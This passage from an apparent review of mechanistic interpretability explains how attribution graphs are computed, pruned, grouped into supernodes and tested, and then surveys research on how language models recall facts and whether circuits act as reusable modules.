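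The edges into a target node t can be calculated without listing every route. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where they used it on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders in place of a CLT. They take the direction that t reads and send it backwards through the frozen model. At each earlier node, they take the dot product of the result and the vector that the node writes. One backward pass gives every edge into t, and they repeat this for each target, up to 7,500 features. A graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters.

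These edges are exact for the local replacement model, unlike the scores from attribution patching. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects the output mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

### From edges to influence

Because everything between features is linear, a feature's preactivation (its value before the threshold) is the sum of its incoming edges. Take an invented graph with one output logit and a feature t. Feature t receives 1.2 from feature s1, −0.2 from feature s2, 0.1 from a token and 0.3 from an error node:

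1.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.4

If 1.4 is above the threshold, t is active with that value. If its virtual weight to the logit is 1.5, its edge to the logit is 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1. The logit also receives 0.9 directly from s1, for a total of 3.0. In a real graph, s1 and s2 would have incoming edges of their own, but here they are starting points.

We now want to know how much each node matters to the logit through all paths together. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total flowing into the same target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The absolute values of the edges into t add up to 1.8, so s1 supplies 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.667 of its input. The logit gets 0.7 of its input from t and 0.3 from s1. The influence of s1 is the sum of its direct path and its path through t:

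0.3 + 0.7 × 0.667 = 0.77

| Node | Edge into t | Edge into the logit | Share of t's input | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.77 |
| s2 | −0.2 | none | 0.111 | 0.08 |
| Token | 0.1 | none | 0.056 | 0.04 |
| Error node | 0.3 | none | 0.167 | 0.12 |
| t | none | 2.1 | none | 0.70 |

The four starting points have a combined influence of 1, apart from rounding. Feature t isn't one of them, because it only passes on what it receives.

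A real graph has far too many paths to add up by hand. If A is the matrix of normalised edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is their sum:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and the closed form replaces the sum with one matrix inversion. In the example, the entry for s1 and the logit is 0.3 in A and 0.467 in A². It is zero from A³ onwards because no path has more than two steps. When a graph has several output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence on them, weighting each token by its probability.

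Influence ignores sign, so it shouldn't be read as a share of the output. Feature s2 lowers the logit by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, yet it has a positive influence of 0.08. If we keep the signs, s1 contributes 0.9 + 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.7 of the logit's 3.0, or 90%, but its influence is 77%. Influence does seem to be a reasonable way to rank nodes. On 20 prompts, it predicted how much ablating a feature would change the output better than the feature's direct edge or activation did.

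### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To make the graph readable, researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total influence, usually 80%. They then do the same for the edges with a cut-off of 98%, scoring each edge by its normalised strength times the influence of its target.

In the invented graph, the five influences in the table add up to 1.70, and 80% of that is 1.36. Features s1 and t together have an influence of 1.47. If the rule applied to every node, it would keep those two and remove the other three.

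In practice, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the cut-offs by hand. They pruned the graph for another acronym prompt, about an "International Advanced Security Group", at four different levels:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
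| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here is roughly the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors. It is unrelated to the necessity test that Arora and colleagues also call completeness. The graph at 0.95 has more than four times as many nodes as the default one, for a gain of 0.17 in completeness. The smaller graph is clearly better for reading, but choosing a size is a problem when measuring how much of the model a behaviour uses, because the same output on the same prompt could have a circuit of 27 nodes or 236. As with neurons, each feature is also counted once for every token position where it is active.

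The effect of the cut-off depends on how the transcoder is trained. In a review of the method, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations compared graphs made sparse by training with graphs made sparse by pruning. They got the best results by combining the two, and they advise training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

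### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph still contains many features that do nearly the same job. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues combine them into one supernode.

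Grouping the features into supernodes makes the acronym graph easy to follow. The "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" supernodes each promote features for saying the right letter in the right place. The features for "D" and "A" feed a supernode for saying "DA", and all of these lead to features for saying "DAG". Each word also has a direct path to the output through attention heads alone. Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that an N has already appeared. The word "Analytics" acts mostly through supernodes in layer 13 and beyond, in a model with 18 layers.

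The grouping depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by the text that activates them, the tokens they promote, or their connections, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They also included some polysemantic features if one of their meanings fitted. They tried automatic clustering, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. The supernode for "D" has six features and the one for "A" in second place has one, but because of how the groups were chosen, we can learn little about the model from their sizes.

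### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusion drawn from it about the original model is a hypothesis. To test such a hypothesis, researchers change some features, apply the change to the original model, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

CLT features are awkward to change because each one writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, part of layer 3's output may result from layer 2's. If researchers subtract the feature at layer 2, let the model recompute layer 3, and subtract the feature again there, they remove some of its effect twice.

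Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate once what each MLP output in that range would be with the feature changed. They then fix the outputs at those values, so only later layers respond to the change. They keep attention patterns frozen throughout.

In the acronym graph, the researchers set every feature in a supernode to the opposite of its original value. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the supernode for saying "DA". Suppressing the single feature for "A" in second place had little effect on the output at this strength, but a clear effect at five times the strength. The researchers often need such large changes, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

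These results are weaker evidence than they look. When attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost bound to match the graph, because both come from the same linear weights. The main test is therefore whether indirect effects match, such as the effect of "Analytics" on the output through the features for "DA". For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the output.

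Hanna and Ameisen tested knock-on effects more directly. Given a similar example and then "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" are already active at this point and feed features for saying "a" or "an". Across the dataset, setting such planning features to zero made models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five helped on examples that models had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not. When they repeated the changes with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained, the effects were much weaker. The path through the "a" or "an" features therefore matters, as in the graph. On prompts that called for "a", which models favour anyway, the changes did almost nothing.

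Even a well-tested graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare such graphs to execution traces, which record a single run of a program step by step. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find what many prompts have in common, researchers need many graphs, so the time spent on each one matters.

### Open tools and automatic labels

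Most of the procedure is now available as free software. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) calculates graphs, displays them and runs interventions, tasks that previously required several separate libraries. Hanna and Piotrowski developed it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. According to its PyPI page, it supports open models from several developers, including Qwen-3 up to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 up to 27 billion and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma 2 2B runs on Google Colab's free GPUs. The default cut-offs are the same 80% for nodes and 98% for edges.

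Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, lets people make graphs, group nodes and change features without installing anything. Its users had made more than 7,000 graphs when Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that the site was extending its tracing to attention. Researchers can also train their own CLT with the library from Draye and colleagues and use it in circuit-tracer. *CircuitKIT* provides thirteen methods of finding circuits of heads and MLP blocks through one interface.

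The slow step is interpretation. Grouping and labelling one graph by hand can take one to two hours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated it for graphs made of MLP neurons, with RelP supplying the scores. For each neuron u, they calculate an attribution profile with two parts:

input(i) = xᵢ · ∂a_u/∂xᵢ

output(j) = a_u · ∂logitⱼ/∂a_u

The input part shows how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token i, and the output part shows how much the neuron adds to each candidate next token j. People usually label a neuron from the text around where it fires and the tokens it directly promotes. This can miss a lot, since in Llama 3.1 8B the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

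ADAG then measures how similar two neurons are. It calculates the cosine similarity p of their input profiles and the cosine similarity q of their output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and combines them as 2pq ÷ (p + q). If two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, q is zero and so is the combined score. ADAG averages the scores over prompts and uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into supernodes. One language model proposes labels for each supernode. Another tries to predict the supernode's profile from each label alone, and ADAG keeps the label that yields the best predictions.

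On a task about state capitals, labels written by language models scored about as well as human labels for the input profiles (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for the output profiles (0.81 and 0.65). Language models also do the scoring, which may favour labels written in their own style.

The grouping is less well supported. Researchers choose how many supernodes ADAG makes. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.07 with 16 supernodes and 0.19 with 64. At values this low, many neurons are hardly more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group. The scores are therefore little evidence that the boundaries between supernodes are real divisions in the model, though the supernodes may be convenient summaries.

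In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method. They gave the language model GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature and asked it to group the features into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. They tested the method on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model being traced has to identify the state first. It found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them.

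Researchers can also look for circuits without starting from a hypothesis. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model pick out ten for people to read, two of which were interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River".

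The method uses only the feature descriptions, so it ignores where features sit in the model and how they are connected. On arithmetic, where earlier studies had already identified the structure, the method's labels were too coarse to capture it.

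## Factual recall as seen in traced circuits

Studies have found that a model's recall of a fact, such as when it continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", is spread over several layers and token positions. Earlier studies had pointed to a single component, which would have let researchers measure the resources behind a fact by finding that component and recording its size. One study is a partial exception to the later findings, because much of what its model could recall about a person or place depended on a single neuron.

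### Early attempts to locate facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a version of activation patching that uses noise instead of a contrasting prompt. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model usually stopped predicting "Seattle". They then restored one original activation at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

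Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token alone recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers respond to the subject by adding facts about it to the stream, and that attention later copies this information to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact equally well.

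They tested the idea by editing facts. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the last matrix of one MLP, W, as a lookup table. The key k* is the pattern of neuron activity that the subject produces, and the value is the vector that the MLP then writes. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a value v* that leads to the answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

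W′ = W + (v* − W·k*) · (C⁻¹·k*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹·k*)ᵀ·k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change small for other subjects. On a standard test set, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This result shows that changing one matrix is enough to change the answer, which could be true even if the original fact was stored somewhere else. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that causal tracing does not reliably identify the best layer to edit.

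Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a fact reaches the output. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen words, a few neighbouring layers at a time. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", blocking the words outside the subject cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject had its effect in later layers, where it cut the probability by up to 60%. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") first and information about the subject later.

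Geva and colleagues also converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". On average, nearly half of the top 50 tokens in the upper layers were related to the subject, and the early MLPs supplied most of this information. On this account, early MLPs add many facts about the Colosseum to the vector at its last token, the words "is in" indicate that a place should come next, and attention heads then extract "Rome" from that vector. Geva and colleagues observed attention heads extracting the answer in about 70% of predictions.

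Two follow-ups complicated this account. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to trace, neuron by neuron, how a model gets from an athlete's name to their sport, but found no clean lookup step. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found several mechanisms that add to the same answer. Some attention heads respond mostly to the subject and raise the scores of many of its attributes. Others respond mostly to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, and the right answer gets support from both kinds of head.

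### How many layers and neurons a fact needs

Much of Geva and colleagues' account still holds, but the step in which the subject's vector gains its facts takes more than one layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, worked out which layers this step needs. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vector at "Angela Merkel" through only a few chosen layers. At the layers they skipped, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so anything those layers contributed would favour "English". If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

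They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the subject's vector needed no further processing after layer 4.6 (of 32) in Llama and layer 8.0 (of 36) in Qwen. The average path to that point had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. At least one layer was skipped in 79% of the Qwen paths but only 33% of the Llama paths, so "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better.

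When Hochman and colleagues allowed the paths to end later, they found a second working set of layers for about 80% of the facts. These alternative paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the beginning of one path also worked with the end of the other. It's hard to say how many layers the model uses to recall a fact with more than one path, because counting only the shortest path leaves out other layers that can produce the same answer. But the model may never use the deeper paths when nobody intervenes, and Hochman and colleagues say they could be remnants of training.

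They also suggest that editing and tracing locate facts in different places because an edit can succeed at any step the computation has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored.

The evidence that single neurons control factual recall is mixed. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or thing. They found the best candidate in Qwen2.5-7B for each of 200 well-known names, and 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. Multiplying Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

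Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with X and switched on the matching neuron at that position. The right answer was among the model's top five tokens in 63% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they switched on the neuron for a different name. They included only questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, and they chose the best strength separately for each name, which makes the result look better. Multiplying by −3 is also a stronger intervention than ablation, because it pushes the stream in the opposite direction.

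The neuron's output vector is fixed, so other parts of the model still have to use it to retrieve Obama's spouse or birthplace. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as access points to circuits spread over the rest of the model. A single neuron can therefore be necessary for recalling a fact but be a very small part of what the model uses to recall it. Some entity cells also correspond to more than one name. Yona and colleagues list the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Japan and the Empire of Japan.

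The effects were weaker and less consistent in the six other models tested. This may partly explain why Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

A neuron can affect an answer without storing it, as an earlier search for "knowledge neurons" shows. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used gradients to pick out neurons that seemed to hold particular facts in BERT, an older kind of transformer that reads text in both directions. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeats the method on 20 prompts in a model that reads left to right. Many of the same neurons came up for nearly every prompt, although "Paris" and "Jupiter" should depend on different neurons if those neurons store facts. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons seem to promote common function words, so removing them leaves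 more probability for the right answer. It is still an open question what the original neurons do in BERT.

These findings are evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in a single location. They are compatible with the more general view that MLPs are one place where models store facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) lists probing and editing studies in support of that view.

### Two paths to "basketball"

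An attribution graph can follow one fact through all the layers and token positions at once. Ameisen and colleagues traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their 18-layer model, which gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has two main paths:

- The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for sport and for saying the name of a sport. These raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports.
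- The name activates features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities, which activate features for discussions of basketball. These raise the logit of basketball and lower that of football.

Some features, including those for Michael Jordan, also affect the output directly through attention heads.

Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the basketball logit and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode, as we would expect if the paths run in parallel. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball also had a large effect. Since the researchers kept attention fixed, the experiment could not show whether one path affects where the other path's attention heads attend.

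This is close to the additive account from 2024, since "basketball" ranks ahead of other sports because both paths support it. The graph also has no clean lookup step. The supernode for Michael Jordan combines features for the name "Michael", a layer 1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and several polysemantic features, one of which responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that a complex set of mechanisms adds information about Jordan at the last token of the name, and they note that this agrees with *Fact Finding*.

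### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Some questions require recalling one fact in order to look up another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first identify Texas and then look up its capital.

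In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features then activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips the "Texas" step.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the features for saying a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

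The most convincing test swapped the features for one state with those for another. The researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced this result. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed stronger interventions.

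Arora and colleagues repeated the study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using MLP neurons as units and 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron whose contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers, apart from 12 they excluded by hand, which left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

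Finding such similar groups in a different model, with a different kind of unit, is good evidence for the two-step account. It's weaker evidence about the circuit's size, because the researchers knew which groups to look for and the 23 neurons are only 9% of those above the threshold. The groups are also less specific than their labels. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one of which responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the neurons for saying "Austin" is described as promoting words that end in "un". Either a combination of such neurons determines the exact city, or the information about it travels partly by other routes, such as attention heads.

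One neuron in layer 23 has a clearer role. According to its automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By changing only this neuron's strength, Arora and colleagues switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions. The neuron seems to influence the type of answer in the same way whichever state is involved.

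### When two-step recall fails

The Dallas example is a success case. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and models often fail at questions of this kind. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their written reasoning switched off. From memory, they correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-step questions, even though they could recall each fact on its own. When the prompt supplied the facts, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. So the models can combine facts without writing anything down, but they have difficulty combining facts they must recall.

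*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier tracing work on these failures. Models often retrieve the intermediate entity, the equivalent of Texas, but their higher layers do not use it. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) offers a more specific explanation based on timing. Shi gave models phrases like "the country of citizenship of" a named person, followed by a question about that country. At the end of the phrase, Shi replaced the model's vector with the one the model forms when reading the country's name. In the early to middle layers (2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B), this raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the country. In late layers, the replacement did not help. The second step seems able to use the first fact only if it arrives by the middle layers.

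Shi used fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run, to teach models new facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models repeated the new fact 97 to 100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-step questions that depended on it. With the original facts, they had correctly answered 51 to 54% of the same questions.

Shi found that fine-tuning had hardly changed the vector at the phrase for the person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 24, that vector was no closer to the model's representation of the new country than before. The model had learned to output the new country's name, but the second step still used the old country. When Shi inserted the correct vector at that single position, accuracy rose from under 30% to about 54% in Qwen2.5-7B.

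Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the vector at the phrase towards the model's own representation of the new country. Accuracy on the two-step questions in Qwen2.5-7B rose to 71%, higher than with the facts from the original training, so the second step had already been working before this change.

The parts of a model that let it state a person's new citizenship can differ from the parts that let it use that citizenship to answer another question. A trace of a single-step question would therefore miss part of what it means for a model to have a fact.

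### Known and unknown names

A model also needs a way to handle questions it can't answer. Michael Batkin is an invented or at least obscure name. When asked which sport he plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it cannot find a record of him. If the researchers remove the chat format and let the model continue the text, it makes up an answer, pickleball.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. This group is on by default because features that respond to any exchange between a user and the assistant activate it. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further, and those features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

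When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "basketball". To test this, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin. The model then output a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features for the question about Jordan sometimes made the model output words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

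The same mechanism accounts for at least one invented answer that the model gave without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known answer" and "known entity" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

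The features appear to respond to familiar names, even when the model lacks the particular fact. Once they switch off the refusal, the model produces the most plausible answer it can, and a well-known deep learning paper is a reasonable guess for Karpathy.

The account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Still, earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues using sparse autoencoders also found features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model answers. The circuit for recalling a fact in a chat model therefore has a part that affects whether the model answers but not the content of the answer.

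### Shared parts and separate parts

These cases suggest that some parts of a recall circuit serve many facts and others serve one or a few. Editing the model can isolate these parts, because it changes one fact while the prompt stays the same. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma 2 2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. They then compared the attribution graphs from before and after the edit.

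The features that disappeared included ones that respond to the Louvre, the Grand Palais and the French Revolution. The new ones included features for Rome in Italy, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. The fact therefore included more than the name of a city. The new features appeared mainly at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10 and at the end of the prompt in late layers.

The first of these places lies within the layers that MEMIT edits, so it is poor evidence about where the model normally stores the fact. Some features there also appeared in as many as 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated, so they probably reflect the editing method. The cross-layer transcoder was also less accurate on the edited fact after the edit, because the researchers had to use one trained on the original model.

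For 24 edits, they tested the selected features by switching groups of them on or off in the unedited model. The new features raised the new answer's logit by 10.0 relative to the average token, while an equal number of the most influential features raised it by 5.9. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well. Comparing graphs therefore helps find the content that an edit adds, but it is little better than ranking features by influence for finding content that was already there.

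Facts that change over time are useful for finding the parts that circuits share. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) traced questions about sport, politics and culture that mention a year between 2020 and 2024. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features at the year's tokens appeared in every graph, most of them in layers 4 to 7. They respond to patterns such as four-digit numbers used as years. Other features appeared only for a particular year, and some of these respond to events of that year, such as the coronavirus pandemic. The general and year-specific features overlap in the same layers, so the model doesn't seem to detect a year in earlier layers and identify which year it is in later ones.

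Govindan and colleagues then reversed and doubled the activity of the 31 shared features. Before the intervention, when a question was about 2020, the model gave the answer for that year a probability 0.052 higher than the most recent answer. Afterwards, the most recent answer was higher by 0.036. Doing the same to 31 random features left the original gap almost unchanged, at 0.050. The shifts are small, but they fit the idea that the model uses the same features to take account of the date when recalling facts from quite different subjects.

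Govindan and colleagues also report higher-layer features that respond to particular periods, which searches with EAP-IG had not found. Whether parts of a circuit look shared or separate therefore depends partly on the method and the unit of analysis.

The shared part is easier to identify because researchers can test the same units on many questions, as Arora and colleagues did with their neuron in layer 23. The content of a single fact is harder to isolate because it involves features at the subject's tokens and at the end of the prompt, in both early and late layers, and many facts also have backup paths. Even with perfect traces, counting resources one fact at a time would overcount the shared units. If researchers traced 50 state capitals separately and added up the units, they would count the neuron for saying a capital up to 50 times.

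## When a circuit counts as a module

If 50 questions about state capitals use the same neuron, it makes sense to measure that neuron once and treat it as a part that all 50 share. A module is a circuit that researchers can treat as one reusable part in this way. To qualify, it should pass four tests:

- necessity: ablating the circuit harms the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size
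- sufficiency: the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else
- consistency: most of the same units recur from one example of the task to the next
- specificity: ablating the circuit harms its own task much more than it harms other tasks

A circuit can pass some of these and fail others. The entire model passes the first three, but it isn't specific to anything. The neuron that Yona and colleagues found for Barack Obama is necessary and specific but not sufficient.

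Li and Subramani looked for circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. On the task of working out which of two people receives an object, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples. Ablating all 256 left the model's accuracy at 100%, so they were not necessary for choosing the right name. But ablating the features that mattered most on each particular example reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right person differ from example to example.

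### Recurring circuits and specific circuits

Papers on circuits usually report only necessity and sufficiency. Li and Subramani added consistency and specificity, and measured them on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the task with two people, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

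For each task, they scored every unit on 1,000 examples, using EAP-IG. An example's circuit is the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit is every unit that appears in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. Consistency and specificity are then

reuse = average over examples of (units that the example's circuit shares with the task's circuit ÷ units in the example's circuit)

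specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task by ablating its own circuit − average accuracy lost on that task by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

They measured accuracy on 200 further examples per task, with matched random sets as the control for necessity. They also repeated the whole procedure with RelP, which often selects different units but leads to the same contrast:

| Units | Scores | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
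|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur reliably, but with EAP-IG scores, ablating the addition circuit hurts performance on the science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but on a typical task, only about 4% of the neurons that matter on one example are in the recurring set. The averages also obscure some failures. The circuits for true-or-false logic had low necessity with either kind of unit, and removing the neuron circuit for the task with two people did not lower accuracy.

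The results for heads and blocks are partly due to how few of them there are. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so an example's circuit can hold 24. On average, between 20 and 24 of those are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26. The circuits of any two tasks are therefore bound to share most of their units. In the Llama and Qwen models, which have many more heads, the overlap is smaller but still large. The units that two tasks share make up 45 to 49% of the two circuits combined.

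In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 units belong to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks serve functions common to every task, such as supplying stored knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form, but they didn't test what the blocks do. They did examine the other three units, which are attention heads. One mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when no other token is useful to them. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. Another attends to whatever the task is about: the digits in an addition problem, the true and false values in a logic problem, or the names in the task with two people. The third divides its attention between the start of the text and the body of the prompt, including the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

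A circuit may still contain a part specific to its task, even if it shares many units with other circuits. To check, the researchers compared circuits in pairs and separated the units both circuits had from those only one had, this time counting only units that appear in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the units that only one circuit had usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own. For addition, however, ablating those units removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, which makes addition the best candidate for a module among the six tasks.

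The low reuse of neurons also depends on the researchers' choice to include 10% of a model's neurons in each example's circuit. That is between about 23,000 and 35,000 neurons, far more than the 200 or so that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement, and many of them probably contribute very little. In Gemma 2 2B, 851 neurons recur on addition when each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, and 348 still recur when it has only about 2,400. The recurring share of an example's circuit therefore rises from 3.6% to 14.5%. At least on addition, the most influential neurons recur at a higher rate than the top 10% as a whole, though still much less often than heads and blocks.

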